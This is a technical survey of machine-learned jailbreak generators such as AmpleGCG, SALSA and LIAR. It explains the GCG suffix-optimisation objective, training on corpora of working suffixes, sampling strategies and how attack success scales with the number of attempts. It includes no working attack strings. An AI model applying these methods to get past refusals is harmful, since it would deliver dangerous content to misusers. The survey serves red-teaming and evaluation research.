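# Learned generators of jailbreak prompts: adversarial manifolds, sampling at scale and the measurement of attack success

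## What a jailbreak generator is

A jailbreak generator is a machine-learning model that writes inputs meant to make another model, usually a chatbot, comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Researchers train the generator on a collection of earlier attacks, called the attack corpus, and the generator can then produce new ones within seconds. Many generators write suffixes, which are short strings of tokens (words, word fragments and symbols) that follow the request and often look like gibberish. Before generators, such automated attacks came from search procedures that started from scratch for each one. Researchers disagree about whether the success of generators shows that effective attacks have something in common that a model can learn, or only that some attacks will succeed if enough weak ones are tried.

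### Refusal, jailbreaks and access

Large language models learn from text scraped from the internet, much of it objectionable. Developers therefore add safety training, which uses examples and human preferences to teach the model to decline harmful requests. The trained model usually responds to such requests with a short apology and a statement that it cannot help, which *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) calls a refusal message. Safety training does not reliably remove the ability to answer. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this training as a repair made afterwards to models that can already produce the harmful content.

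A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's refusal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it formally as a transformation that maps a request to a new prompt. Adding a suffix is one such transformation, and leaving the request unchanged is a limiting case, so asking again counts as an attack and can serve as a baseline for the others. A judge (a person, a rule or a classifier) then marks each response as a success or a failure.

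An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. White-box access lets the attacker read the model's parameters and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send text and read the answers. Jain and colleagues point out that anyone who holds a model's parameters can fine-tune the refusals away and doesn't need a suffix. The practical concern is therefore transfer, in which an attack developed on an open source model also works on a target model whose parameters are secret.

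### The search that came before

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, supplies the suffixes in several of the corpora on which generators train. Write x for the request, s for the suffix and y for an opening phrase in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. GCG looks for the suffix that minimises

L = −log p(y | x + s),

where the plus sign means placing one string after the other, and p is the probability that the model begins its response with y. L is zero if the model is certain to begin that way, and it grows as the opening becomes less likely.

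Zou and colleagues targeted the opening of a response instead of a complete harmful answer because many different answers could satisfy a request, and choosing one would tie the suffix to that request. A model that begins by agreeing also tends to continue. The target opening restates the request because a suffix could otherwise make a word of agreement more likely by replacing the harmful request with an innocent one.

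Minimising L is awkward because tokens are discrete and can't be changed slightly. GCG uses gradients to estimate which single-token replacements look promising at each position in the suffix. It then draws a random batch of them, computes L exactly for each, keeps the best and repeats. An older method, AutoPrompt, differs mainly in choosing one position before each step. Zou and colleagues used each method to optimise a single suffix over 25 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, then tried it on 100 others. The GCG suffix succeeded on 84% of them and the AutoPrompt suffix on 35%. Suffixes that work across requests are called universal. Some also transferred to other models. One that Zou and colleagues optimised on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded on 47.4% of 388 requests to GPT-3.5, but on only 1.8% with Claude 2. These results are all for models from 2023.

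The GCG search took a lot of computation. Jain and colleagues note that one to five gradient computations can be enough to attack an image classifier. They put GCG five to six orders of magnitude higher, at 513,000 model evaluations for their standard run. Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, give about 1,000 iterations per suffix as typical. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, ran a separate GCG search for each of 100 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which took 122 hours in total. Their own generator, a language model fine-tuned on suffixes from earlier GCG runs, produced 200 suffixes for each of the same requests in a total of six minutes.

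That comparison somewhat favors the generator. A universal GCG suffix took six hours, not 122. The six minutes also seem to cover only writing the suffixes, since Liao and Sun give about four seconds per request for that step alone, and the target model still has to answer 20,000 prompts. To build the corpus, they also ran GCG on 445 requests, which would take more than 500 hours at the pace of their timing test. A generator requires this computation up front but spreads it over every later use, which is worthwhile if its output keeps working on requests and models outside the corpus.

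Liao and Sun's second reason for wanting a generator was to find as many working suffixes as possible. GCG returns one suffix per run and discards the other candidates, and a developer who knows of only a few working suffixes can fix only a few vulnerabilities.

### Distributions over strings

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a suffix of 20 tokens can take 32,000^20 forms, or about 10^90. Even if only one in 10^60 worked, there would be about 10^30 working suffixes, far too many to list. A search that finds one of them reveals little about the rest.

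A generative model assigns a probability to every string in such a space. Most text models calculate it token by token, multiplying the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Training raises the probability of the strings in the corpus. Sampling then draws strings at random according to the learned probabilities, including some that are not in the corpus. The distribution may depend on the request, as in AmpleGCG, or be the same for every request, as in the generator that Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained on suffixes alone in *SALSA*.

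Some generators add a latent variable, a list of numbers z that acts as a hidden code for the string. To sample, the program draws z from a simple distribution, typically a bell curve in each coordinate, and a network called the decoder turns z into text. In a variational autoencoder, the best-known design of this type, a second network called the encoder learns the reverse mapping from strings to codes. The space of all codes is called the latent space. Training encourages neighbouring codes to decode to related strings, so that a random draw has a fair chance of producing a string that resembles the corpus.

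### Two senses of "manifold"

Many generators are based on the hypothesis that successful attacks lie on or near an "adversarial manifold". A manifold is a smooth set whose dimension may be lower than that of the space around it. The surface of a ball, for example, is two-dimensional but sits in three-dimensional space. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* why the idea suits images. Random pixels almost never form a natural photograph, so photographs are sparse among possible images. But one can always deform a photograph slightly and still have a photograph, so the set of photographs is smooth. Studies that estimate the intrinsic dimension of image collections find values orders of magnitude below the number of pixels.

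Text fits this picture badly. The 10^90 suffixes are separate points, a set of dimension zero, so one cannot be gradually deformed into another. A strict manifold needs a continuous space, and an obvious candidate is the space of token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at a language model's input. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested that space in four open models: GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. On a gently curved manifold of dimension d, the number of tokens within a distance r of a given token grows roughly as r^d, so a plot of the logarithms should be a straight line with slope d. Robinson and colleagues found enough statistically significant breaks in that line to reject the manifold hypothesis in all four models. The test cannot always distinguish a true break in the structure from very sharp curvature,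 and it covers single tokens at the input, not whole suffixes or the deeper layers where a refusal takes shape. Still, the result means that any claim that attacks form a smooth space needs separate evidence.

Work on jailbreaks mostly uses "manifold" more loosely. Rajput and Subramanyam train a variational autoencoder to learn what they call the manifold of adversarial samples, which here means roughly the set of strings that a latent-variable model can produce. But *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (2022) points out that a standard variational autoencoder for continuous data gives every point a positive density, however few latent dimensions it has. A typical text decoder similarly makes every string possible, because it gives every token at least a tiny probability at each step. A short latent code doesn't restrict the output much either. A 20-token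 suffix carries about 300 bits of information, so there are about 10^90 possible suffixes, and ten ordinary 32-bit numbers are enough to give each one its own label.

The loose claim is therefore better understood to mean that the generator concentrates its probability on strings that work, including strings absent from the corpus. Researchers can test this by sampling, and it could be true without any underlying smooth geometry.

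### Two ways to count success

A generator's success depends heavily on the sampling budget, K, which is the number of attempts allowed for each request. The table shows an invented example with four requests and K = 3.

| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fails | succeeds | fails | yes |
| B | succeeds | fails | fails | yes |
| C | fails | fails | fails | no |
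| D | fails | fails | succeeds | yes |

Three of the twelve attempts succeed, so the single-sample success rate is 25%. Three of the four requests have at least one success, so the attack success rate at budget 3 is 75%. The gap between the two rates depends on how the successes are spread across the requests. If all three had fallen on request A, both rates would be 25%.

Chouldechova and colleagues observe that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, since it usually measures the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that work. For example, they calculate that a request that succeeds on 1% of independent attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. The same effect appears on a smaller scale in Zou and colleagues' 2023 results, where the best single suffix succeeded on 34.5% of requests to GPT-4 and at least one of four suffixes succeeded on 46.9%. Papers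 on generators generally report, as their main result, the share of requests that succeed at least once within a fixed number of attempts, often 100 or more.

### Uses, and two explanations

Developers and researchers use generators for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Liao and Sun present theirs as a tool for automating that work. Rajput and Subramanyam suggest filtering generated attacks and feeding some of them back into safety training. Jain and colleagues observe that training on attacks is especially feasible where attacks take little effort to find, as in computer vision. GCG was far too slow to supply attacks as readily. Attackers could also benefit from faster generation, so Rajput and Subramanyam plan to restrict access to their trained generator.

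Their results also show why such a system's success is hard to interpret. Against Llama-2-13b-chat, their generator succeeded on 5% of requests with one attempt per request and 96% with a hundred. They attribute their method's performance to "a shared adversarial structure", and they also describe the individual samples as "comparatively weak" when discussing the effect of the number of attempts.

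One reason to think jailbreak suffixes share structure is that a suffix found for one request can work on others. According to *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a GCG suffix is universal and transferable even if the search used one model and one request. Wang and Qi also learned suffixes from single requests, using a modified objective, and the best of the examples they selected for display succeeded on 96% of other requests. If suffixes do share structure, a generator could learn it. The generator should then need few samples and succeed against models that were not used to build its corpus.

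The rival explanation is that repetition alone can get past a refusal. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that is refused once may get an answer on the tenth try. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent them repeatedly to Llama 2 7B Chat, unaltered and with no suffix or generator, with the randomness of its answers turned up. Within 50 tries, 83% of the requests produced at least one response judged successful. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on this model, under a different judge. Many of the 160 requests were mild enough that answering them would have broken no reasonable policy, so the 83% is less alarming than it sounds.

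Both explanations can be partly true, and a high success rate at a large budget is compatible with either. Suppose one in twenty of a generator's suffixes works. The generator has learned a great deal if random strings work once in a million tries, but nothing useful if they also work once in twenty. Distinguishing these cases requires a control with the same budget, such as random suffixes or the bare request repeated K times.

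## Mathematical arguments about when sampling should succeed

A simple probability calculation shows how much of a generator's success could come from the number of attempts alone. Several recent papers build on that calculation to predict success over many attempts. Others try to prove that a generator will succeed if it imitates working attacks closely enough, or even if it has never seen an attack.

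### Success within K attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a particular request succeeds with probability p, regardless of the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt succeeds independently with a small probability p, an attacker needs about 0.7/p attempts for an even chance of at least one success and about 3/p for a 95% chance. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the formula behind these estimates need not hold for adaptive attacks, in which each attempt depends on earlier answers, or across requests of different difficulty. Strictly, p is the chance that the judge reports a success, so it includes the judge's false positives, which also accumulate over many attempts.

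A generator that draws every suffix afresh and ignores earlier answers satisfies the independence assumption for any one request. But requests differ in difficulty, which lowers the average success rate. If every request has p = 5%, success at K = 100 is 99.4%. If half have p = 9% and half have p = 1%, the average p is still 5%, but success falls to about 82%. The easier half gains almost nothing from its higher p, because it was already nearly certain to succeed, while the harder half fails 37% of the time. The same happens with any spread of difficulties, because (1 − p)^K, the probability that all K attempts fail, is a convex function of p, so its average is never smaller than its value at the average p.

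Rajput and Subramanyam reached a success rate of 96% at K = 100, slightly below the 99.4% that their single-sample rate of 5% would give if all requests were equally difficult. The gap is consistent with some variation in difficulty between requests, but the 5% is a rough estimate from one attempt at each of 100 requests. A true rate of 3% would give 95% at K = 100 without any variation.

When some suffixes work more often than others, an attacker can gain by picking a new one for each attempt. Suppose that, for some request, half of the available suffixes work 9% of the time and half work 1% of the time. An attacker who picks one suffix at random and repeats it 100 times has an 82% chance of at least one success. An attacker who picks at random again before each attempt has a 5% chance each time, and so a 99.4% chance overall. The average success rate per attempt is 5% in both cases, but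 the second attacker avoids the risk of repeating a suffix that rarely works. A generator with varied output can therefore outperform repeated use of a typical suffix from its own corpus, even if it has learned nothing about why suffixes work.

### The hardest requests

At large budgets, most of the remaining failures come from requests with p below roughly 1/K. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a prediction. They assume that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Near zero, the density of the distribution is proportional to p^(α−1), so the share of requests with p below 1/K is proportional to K^(−α). Averaging (1 − p)^K over the whole distribution gives, for large K,

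share of requests with no success ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] K^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole.

One of their simulated cases has α = 0.4 and β = 4, which makes the average p about 9%. After a hundred attempts at each request, about 26% of requests still have no success, and after a thousand, 11% have none. If every request had that average p, fewer than one in 10,000 would have no success after a hundred attempts.

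To use the law, Feng and colleagues fit α and β to the success counts from a small number of attempts per request. They then take the failure rate at that budget and scale it down by the power law. They used 100 attempts per request to predict success at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract and 1.25 according to their introduction. A naive baseline had an average error of 12.04 points. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the budget. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random surface changes to the request did worse on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write suffixes, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

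The fitted parameters are specific to one combination of requests, attack, target model and judge, and Feng and colleagues caution that they may change if the requests do. The Beta assumption also implies that the attack will succeed on every request with enough samples. If some requests had p = 0, the true curve would level off below 100%, and an extrapolation from small budgets could miss that plateau.

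Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive a more general law. Let P be the probability that one response to a request is safe, which varies between requests. The share of requests with no success after K attempts is the average of P^K. Halder and colleagues assume only that P has a highest attainable value, written e^(−μ), and that the share of requests within a small relative distance ε of that value is approximately cε^ν. The result, for large K, is

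share of requests with no success ≈ c Γ(ν + 1) e^(−μK) K^(−ν).

The proof divides P by its highest value to get a variable Q with maximum 1. The average of Q^K equals K times the integral, from 0 to 1, of q^(K−1) multiplied by the probability that Q is at least q. The contribution from values of q well below 1 shrinks exponentially as K grows. Near 1, the assumption gives the probability, and substituting s = K(1 − q) turns the integral into K^(−ν) times a gamma function. Multiplying by e^(−μK) then gives the average of P^K.

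If μ = 0, some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, and failures decline only as a power of K. Feng and colleagues' law is of this type, with ν = α. If μ is positive, every request has at least a fixed minimum chance of producing an unsafe response on each attempt, and failures decline exponentially. For example, if P is spread evenly between 0 and 1, 9% of requests have still produced no unsafe response after ten attempts, and 2% after fifty. If P is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, the figures are 3% and 0.01%. Halder and colleagues describe this exponential decline in failures as exponential growth in success, which is inaccurate because success can't exceed 100%.

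On a finite set of requests, whether failures decline exponentially or as a power law depends partly on the range of sampling budgets measured. If every request has some chance of success, failures will decline exponentially at a large enough budget, at a rate set by the hardest request. A power law measured on a benchmark therefore holds only over a limited range of budgets.

### A physical model and its experimental check

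Halder and colleagues also propose a mechanism borrowed from spin glasses, magnetic materials with disordered interactions. In their model, a response is a string of symbols, each +1 or −1. The request determines random interactions between the symbols, which give each string an energy. The model produces low-energy strings more often. At low temperature, these strings form separate clusters, one of which counts as unsafe. An injected prompt, such as a jailbreak suffix, acts as a magnetic field that pulls the response towards the centre of the unsafe cluster.

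Without a field, the weight of the unsafe cluster varies between requests and is sometimes almost zero, which produces a power law. In this case the weight follows a Beta distribution. Feng and colleagues assume this distribution for convenience, but here it follows from the model. A strong field pulls most responses towards the unsafe cluster for every request, which produces exponential decline. The calculation for strong fields assumes very long strings, a simplified rule for generating the interactions, and a safe probability that varies little between requests.

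Halder and colleagues assume that the field points at the unsafe cluster. They justify this with earlier evidence that refusal depends on a particular direction in a language model's internal activations. Their model can therefore show how a shared direction of attack would affect the success curve, but it isn't evidence that real suffixes share one.

In their experiments, Halder and colleagues sent harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection that Zou and colleagues released with GCG, to open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They sent the requests unaltered, with a universal GCG suffix, or with prompts from AutoDAN, a search method that aims for readable text. They drew repeated responses and had Mistral-7B-Instruct judge them. On a suitable logarithmic plot, a power law appears as a straight line and an exponential decline bends downwards. The curves for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-32B-Instruct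 bent downwards under both attacks. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the probability of a safe response was close to 1 for most unaltered requests, and the GCG suffix lowered the top of the distribution to about 0.9. But they report a nearly straight line under attack for a stronger model that they call GPT-Turbo-4.5. They conclude that whether the decline is exponential or follows a power law depends on the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training.

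The agreement is in the shape of the curves. Each fitted curve has three adjustable parameters, and numerical limits flattened some curves once only about one request in a thousand remained. The comparison with unaltered requests is still useful for judging generators. If suffixes merely gave the target model another chance to answer, a generator's curve would match the curve for unaltered requests. A curve that bends downwards where unaltered requests give a straight line indicates that the suffixes raise success on the hardest requests. Suffixes that share a mechanism could do this, as could a sufficiently varied collection of unrelated suffixes.

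### Sampling from an untrained generator

The LIAR attack, described in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), generates varied prompts without training a model on attacks. It uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue the request with up to 30 tokens of ordinary text. Many such continuations are sent to the target model, and the attack succeeds if any response passes the judge. This is a form of best-of-N sampling, which draws several outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers normally choose a score that rewards helpful or safe answers, and LIAR reverses it.

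Formally, let R(x, s) be the log-probability that the target model gives a chosen harmful response to request x with suffix s. Beetham and colleagues look for a distribution of suffixes with a high average R, minus a penalty for departing from GPT-2's distribution ρ₀. The best distribution is proportional to

ρ₀(s | x) exp(R(x, s)/λ),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. It favours suffixes that are both plausible text and effective attacks. Sampling from it directly can be intractable, so LIAR draws K suffixes from ρ₀ and relies on the best of them.

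Their main theorem concerns the gap between LIAR and an optimal attacker, who always uses the suffix with the highest reward. The gap is at most

KL(ρ*, ρ₀)/(K − 1),

where ρ* is the optimal attacker's distribution and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The bound shrinks towards zero as K grows, and Beetham and colleagues infer that LIAR "provably approaches an optimal jailbreak".

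The inference is weaker than it sounds, because the gap measures how a suffix ranks against others rather than whether it succeeds. In the proof, Beetham and colleagues replace each reward with the logarithm of its percentile among the suffixes that GPT-2 writes. If there are no ties, the percentile of a random suffix is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the best of K suffixes has an average log-percentile of −1/K. The optimal attacker's log-percentile is 0, so the gap is about 1/K for every target model, including one that refuses everything. The best of a thousand suffixes ranks very high among GPT-2's suffixes, but it may still fail. Whether it works depends on the share of GPT-2's continuations that succeed, which is p in the budget formula.

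That share varies greatly between target models. The table compares the success rates Beetham and colleagues measured on 104 AdvBench requests with the rates the budget formula would give if every request had the same p.

| Attempts | Vicuna-7B, measured | Vicuna-7B, equal difficulty | Llama-2-7B, measured | Llama-2-7B, equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6% | 12.6% | 0.65% | 0.65% |
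| 10 | 53.1% | 74% | 2.3% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 97.1% | over 99.9% | 3.9% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 100% | over 99.9% | 9.3% | 99.9% |

On Llama-2-7B, a few requests account for nearly all the successes, and increasing the sampling budget tenfold adds little. A calculation from the average p alone would have been wrong by 90 percentage points at K = 1,000.

As a control with the same number of samples, Beetham and colleagues also repeated bare requests to Vicuna-7B. On AdvBench, 100 repetitions succeeded on 6.7% of requests, compared with 97.1% with GPT-2's suffixes. On MaliciousInstruct, another set of requests, the single-sample success rates were almost equal, at 27% for the bare request and 25% with a suffix, but at K = 100 they rose to 43% and 100%. Repeating the bare requests succeeded mostly on those that Vicuna was already fairly likely to answer, while varying the suffixes spread the successes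 over the whole set.

Comparing generators also shows the value of variety. When Llama-2-7B-chat wrote the suffixes instead of GPT-2, 33% of single attempts against Vicuna-7B succeeded, but the success rate rose only to 41% at K = 100. Beetham and colleagues attribute this to less varied output from the larger models.

The judge behind these success rates looked for keywords in roughly the first 30 tokens of the response. Beetham and colleagues also acknowledge that an appended sentence can turn the request into a different, milder one, so some of the advantage over the bare request may come from changed questions. Even so, the Vicuna results undermine the inference that a generator with a high success rate at a large budget has learned an adversarial structure, since GPT-2 had no attack corpus to learn from. Llama-2-7B is a better test of what training adds. On that model, AdvPrompter, a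 generator trained to produce attacks, reached 28.9% at K = 100, against 3.9% for LIAR, whereas the two were within a percentage point of each other on Vicuna-7B.

### The Safety-Net measure

Beetham and colleagues also propose a measure of resistance to jailbreaks, which they call the Safety-Net. It compares two hypothetical models. Developers train one to maximise an unsafe reward, and they train the other towards the same reward but start from a safety-trained model and penalise departures from its behaviour. The Safety-Net is the difference in unsafe reward between them. If it is small, the safety training was easy to undo. Write R_u for the unsafe reward of a response and R_s for its safe reward. Beetham and colleagues prove that the Safety-Net is at most

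max(R_u − R_s) − min(R_u − R_s),

where the maximum and minimum are over all possible responses. The proof assumes that training reaches its exact optimum in each case.

The paper treats a larger value of this bound as a sign of a safer model, but that doesn't follow from the theorem. A low upper bound would prove that the Safety-Net is small, but with a high one the Safety-Net could still be any smaller size, including zero.

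To make the estimate practical, Beetham and colleagues simplify further by setting the safe reward to the negative of the unsafe one and generating ten suffixes per request. They then calculate how improbable an agreeing first word is after each suffix, and take the difference between the highest and lowest results. Among six models, Llama-2-7B had the highest score and was the hardest to attack, but Pythia-7B had the third-highest score and was among the easiest. The correlation between the score and average attack success, calculated from their published figures, is about −0.59, which could easily arise by chance with six models. Beetham and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept.

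### Does imitating a corpus guarantee success?

Rajput and Subramanyam offer a short argument, which they describe as an intuition, for why a generator trained on working suffixes should itself produce working suffixes. Let J(s) be the share of requests on which suffix s succeeds against a given target model. Let p_A be the distribution that gives equal probability to each of the 1,686 suffixes in their corpus, and let p_θ be the generator's distribution. Averaging J over either distribution gives its mean single-sample success rate. The total variation distance between the distributions is half the sum of |p_θ(s) − p_A(s)| over all strings s. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no strings in common. The claim is that

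|mean success of generator − mean success of corpus| ≤ total variation distance.

This holds because the difference in means is the sum of (p_θ(s) − p_A(s)) J(s) over all strings. Both distributions add up to 1, so the positive values of p_θ(s) − p_A(s) sum to the total variation distance, and the negative values sum to minus that distance. Since J(s) is between 0 and 1, multiplying by it cannot increase the size of any term or change its sign. The difference in means therefore lies between minus the distance and plus the distance.

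The bound is correct, but it gives almost no information about a generator that writes new suffixes. Suppose 95% of the generator's output is absent from the corpus. The corpus distribution gives those strings zero probability, so the distance is at least 0.95. If the corpus suffixes succeed on 60% of requests on average, the bound allows the generator any success rate from 0% to 100%. The bound guarantees a loss of no more than 10 percentage points from the corpus average only if the distance is 0.1 or less, which requires at least 90% of the output to be copies of corpus suffixes.

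Rajput and Subramanyam acknowledge that the corpus is only a finite sample of what the search could produce. If p_A were instead the distribution of all suffixes that GCG might find, new strings would not automatically count against the generator. But 1,686 examples are too few to measure the generator's distance from that distribution. Samples from two distributions spread over billions of different strings would have almost no repeats and almost no overlap, whether the distributions were identical or completely separate.

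The bound also applies only to mean success, and two generators with the same mean can differ widely in success at a budget of K = 100, as the requests with p = 9% and p = 1% show. The argument extends to K suffixes drawn together, but the limit on the difference can then be up to K times as large. For K = 100, a guarantee to within 10 percentage points would require a distance of about 0.001. J also refers to one target model at a time. If the corpus does badly against a new target, a generator that imitates it perfectly will do equally badly, so the bound gives no reason to expect transfer.

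The argument could still hold if we also assume that similar suffixes have similar success rates. Suppose the success rate J changes by at most L for each unit of some distance between strings. If we pair the generator's outputs with corpus suffixes, matching each suffix in proportion to its share of the corpus, the two mean success rates differ by at most L times the average distance within pairs. For example, if distance is the number of differing tokens, L is 5 percentage points and the average pair differs in two tokens, the generator's mean success rate is within 10 points of the corpus's. This bound also covers strings that are not in the corpus, but it is only useful if they are close to ones that are.

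However, counting differing tokens is unlikely to be a good enough measure of distance. Any two suffixes of 20 tokens differ in at most 20 places, so if one never works and another works on 90% of requests, L must be at least 4.5 points per token. Even at this minimum L, a generator whose suffixes differ from the corpus in 15 places could have a success rate up to 67 points lower. A useful guarantee needs a different measure of distance, under which new working suffixes are close to old ones and useless suffixes are far away. Finding such a measure would amount to finding the shared structure that Rajput and Subramanyam hypothesise.

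## Experiments with a generator conditioned on the request

In April 2024, Liao and Sun introduced AmpleGCG, a language model that reads a request and writes suffixes for it. Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) retrained it six months later for *AmpleGCG-Plus*, using more data and a stricter filter. Both papers tested attacks on models from 2023 and 2024 that their developers have since replaced, so the success rates give little indication of how current systems would respond. The experiments still help separate what a generator learns from what it gains by making many attempts.

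### Working suffixes that the search discards

GCG returns only the suffix with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun began their work on AmpleGCG by plotting the loss of every candidate suffix from a GCG search on one AdvBench request and marking the ones that got Llama-2-7B-Chat to comply. Suffixes with lower losses worked more often, but some with very low losses failed and many with higher losses succeeded.

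Liao and Sun trace the failures to the first token of the response. The loss adds up a penalty for each token of the target opening, assuming that the model has already produced the tokens before it. Suppose the opening has 20 tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 2% and is nearly certain of the rest. The loss is then about 3.9, or only 0.2 per token, which looks good. But the model will almost always begin with something else, usually an apology, and go on to refuse. In the failed low-loss suffixes they examined, the target token was at or near the top of the model's predictions at every position except the first. Giving the first few tokens more weight in the search did not fix the problem.

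The first-token problem affects suffixes whose loss is low compared with other candidates, but not those whose loss is close to zero. If the total loss is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the whole opening has a probability above one half, and so does each of its tokens given the tokens before it. A model that always picks the most probable token must then produce the opening.

Even a loss of zero doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) ran 800 GCG attacks on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 and labelled the responses by hand. Outright refusals became rarer as the loss fell, but incomplete, off-topic and sarcastic answers replaced them, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. Forcing the models to start with the target opening, which brings the loss to zero, did not help much. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler,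 Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) calls the objective "inconsistent" because improving it need not improve the attack. In one example, Gemma 1.1 7B had a better than 60% chance of starting with the target opening, but then completed the answer harmlessly.

Liao and Sun responded by keeping every candidate that GCG evaluates and trying them all on the target model. Across 30 requests, this raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 20% to 77%, and on the less guarded Vicuna-7B from 93% to 100%. For each request that succeeded on Llama-2, an average of about 12,300 different suffixes worked. Many of these suffixes were nearly identical, because candidates from the same step of the search differ by only a token or two.

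The increase from 20% to 77% also compares one attempt per request with many. In a later run, Liao and Sun count about 192,000 candidates per request. With that many candidates, one picked at random would have worked about 5% of the time, compared with 20% for the one with the lowest loss. The loss is therefore a weak but useful guide to success, and most of the improvement came from making more attempts. Researchers are still trying to make the search more efficient. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that the search misses promising suffixes because it is greedy and relies on an averaged loss, and they explore several short searches instead of one long one.

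### From candidates to a generator

Trying 192,000 suffixes on every new request is impractical, so Liao and Sun used the successful ones as training data. They ran the search on 445 AdvBench requests and kept a suffix only if two judges both counted the response as a success. One judge checked for typical refusal phrases, and the other, Beaver-Cost, was a model trained to score harmfulness. For 127 requests, no suffix worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The other 318 yielded 58,111 training pairs, each with a request x and a suffix s that worked on it, with at most 200 suffixes per request. To limit near-duplicates, they drew these suffixes from 100 different ranges of loss.

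They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model without safety training, to maximise the sum of

log p_θ(s | x)

over all the pairs, where p_θ is the generator's distribution. The loss that guides GCG plays no part in this objective. The generator learns from suffixes that passed the judges, whatever loss they had.

Finally, Liao and Sun chose group beam search to draw suffixes from the trained generator. Ordinary beam search builds many strings in parallel, keeps the most probable ones at each step and tends to return close variants of the same text. Group beam search splits the strings into groups and penalises a group for choosing the same tokens as the others.

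Their comparison of these methods gives some of the best evidence that the generator learned which suffixes work. With 200 suffixes per request, ordinary beam search succeeded on 94 of 100 test requests and found about 32 working suffixes for each of those 94. Group beam search succeeded on 99 but found only 11 for each. About 15% of the suffixes from ordinary beam search worked, compared with between 5% and 6% of those from group beam search. Suffixes to which the generator assigned higher probability were therefore more likely to succeed. Variety still helped on the most resistant requests, for which the most probable suffixes failed. Random sampling with the least probable tokens excluded did worst, reaching only 94% even with 1,000 draws, because those draws contained just 208 different suffixes.

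### Success at different budgets

Liao and Sun report the usual success rate at each budget and the number of unique successful suffixes, which is the average number of different suffixes that worked per request, among requests with at least one success. The second measure shows how many weaknesses an attack finds after the first, although two suffixes that differ by one token count as separate finds. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 test requests, with the share of working samples calculated from them.

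| Suffixes per request | Requests with a success | Unique successful suffixes | Working share, requests with a success | Working share, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 4.46 | 8.9% | 7.4% |
| 100 | 93% | 6.92 | 6.9% | 6.4% |
| 200 | 99% | 11.03 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 37.66 | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Only about 4% to 9% of the suffixes worked, even on requests where the attack eventually succeeded. This share falls as the budget grows, because the search has to accept less probable strings. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) accordingly groups AmpleGCG with attacks that rely on many attempts, each with a low success rate.

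The requests also differ in difficulty. If every suffix had an independent 7.4% chance of working on every request, at least one of 50 suffixes would work on 98% of requests, but Liao and Sun measured 83%. Group beam search does not draw its suffixes independently, which may explain part of the gap.

AmpleGCG's generator had clearly learned to write suffixes that are far more effective against Llama-2-7B than ordinary text, even though its success rate was 5% per suffix. AmpleGCG broke 93% of AdvBench requests with 100 attempts, whereas LIAR, which appends ordinary text, broke fewer than 10% even with 1,000. The two experiments used different subsets of AdvBench, though AmpleGCG had the stricter judge. Repeating the requests can't explain AmpleGCG's results either. Liao and Sun had the target model always choose its most probable next token, so it would have given the same answer every time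 to a request without a suffix.

### How much does the request matter?

It is less clear whether the generator learned which suffixes suit which requests. Liao and Sun argue that it did, citing its results on hard requests. Their test set included 56 of the 127 requests for which every candidate suffix from the search had failed. AmpleGCG found a working suffix for 54 of these 56 when it generated 100 suffixes per request, and for all 56 when it generated 1,000.

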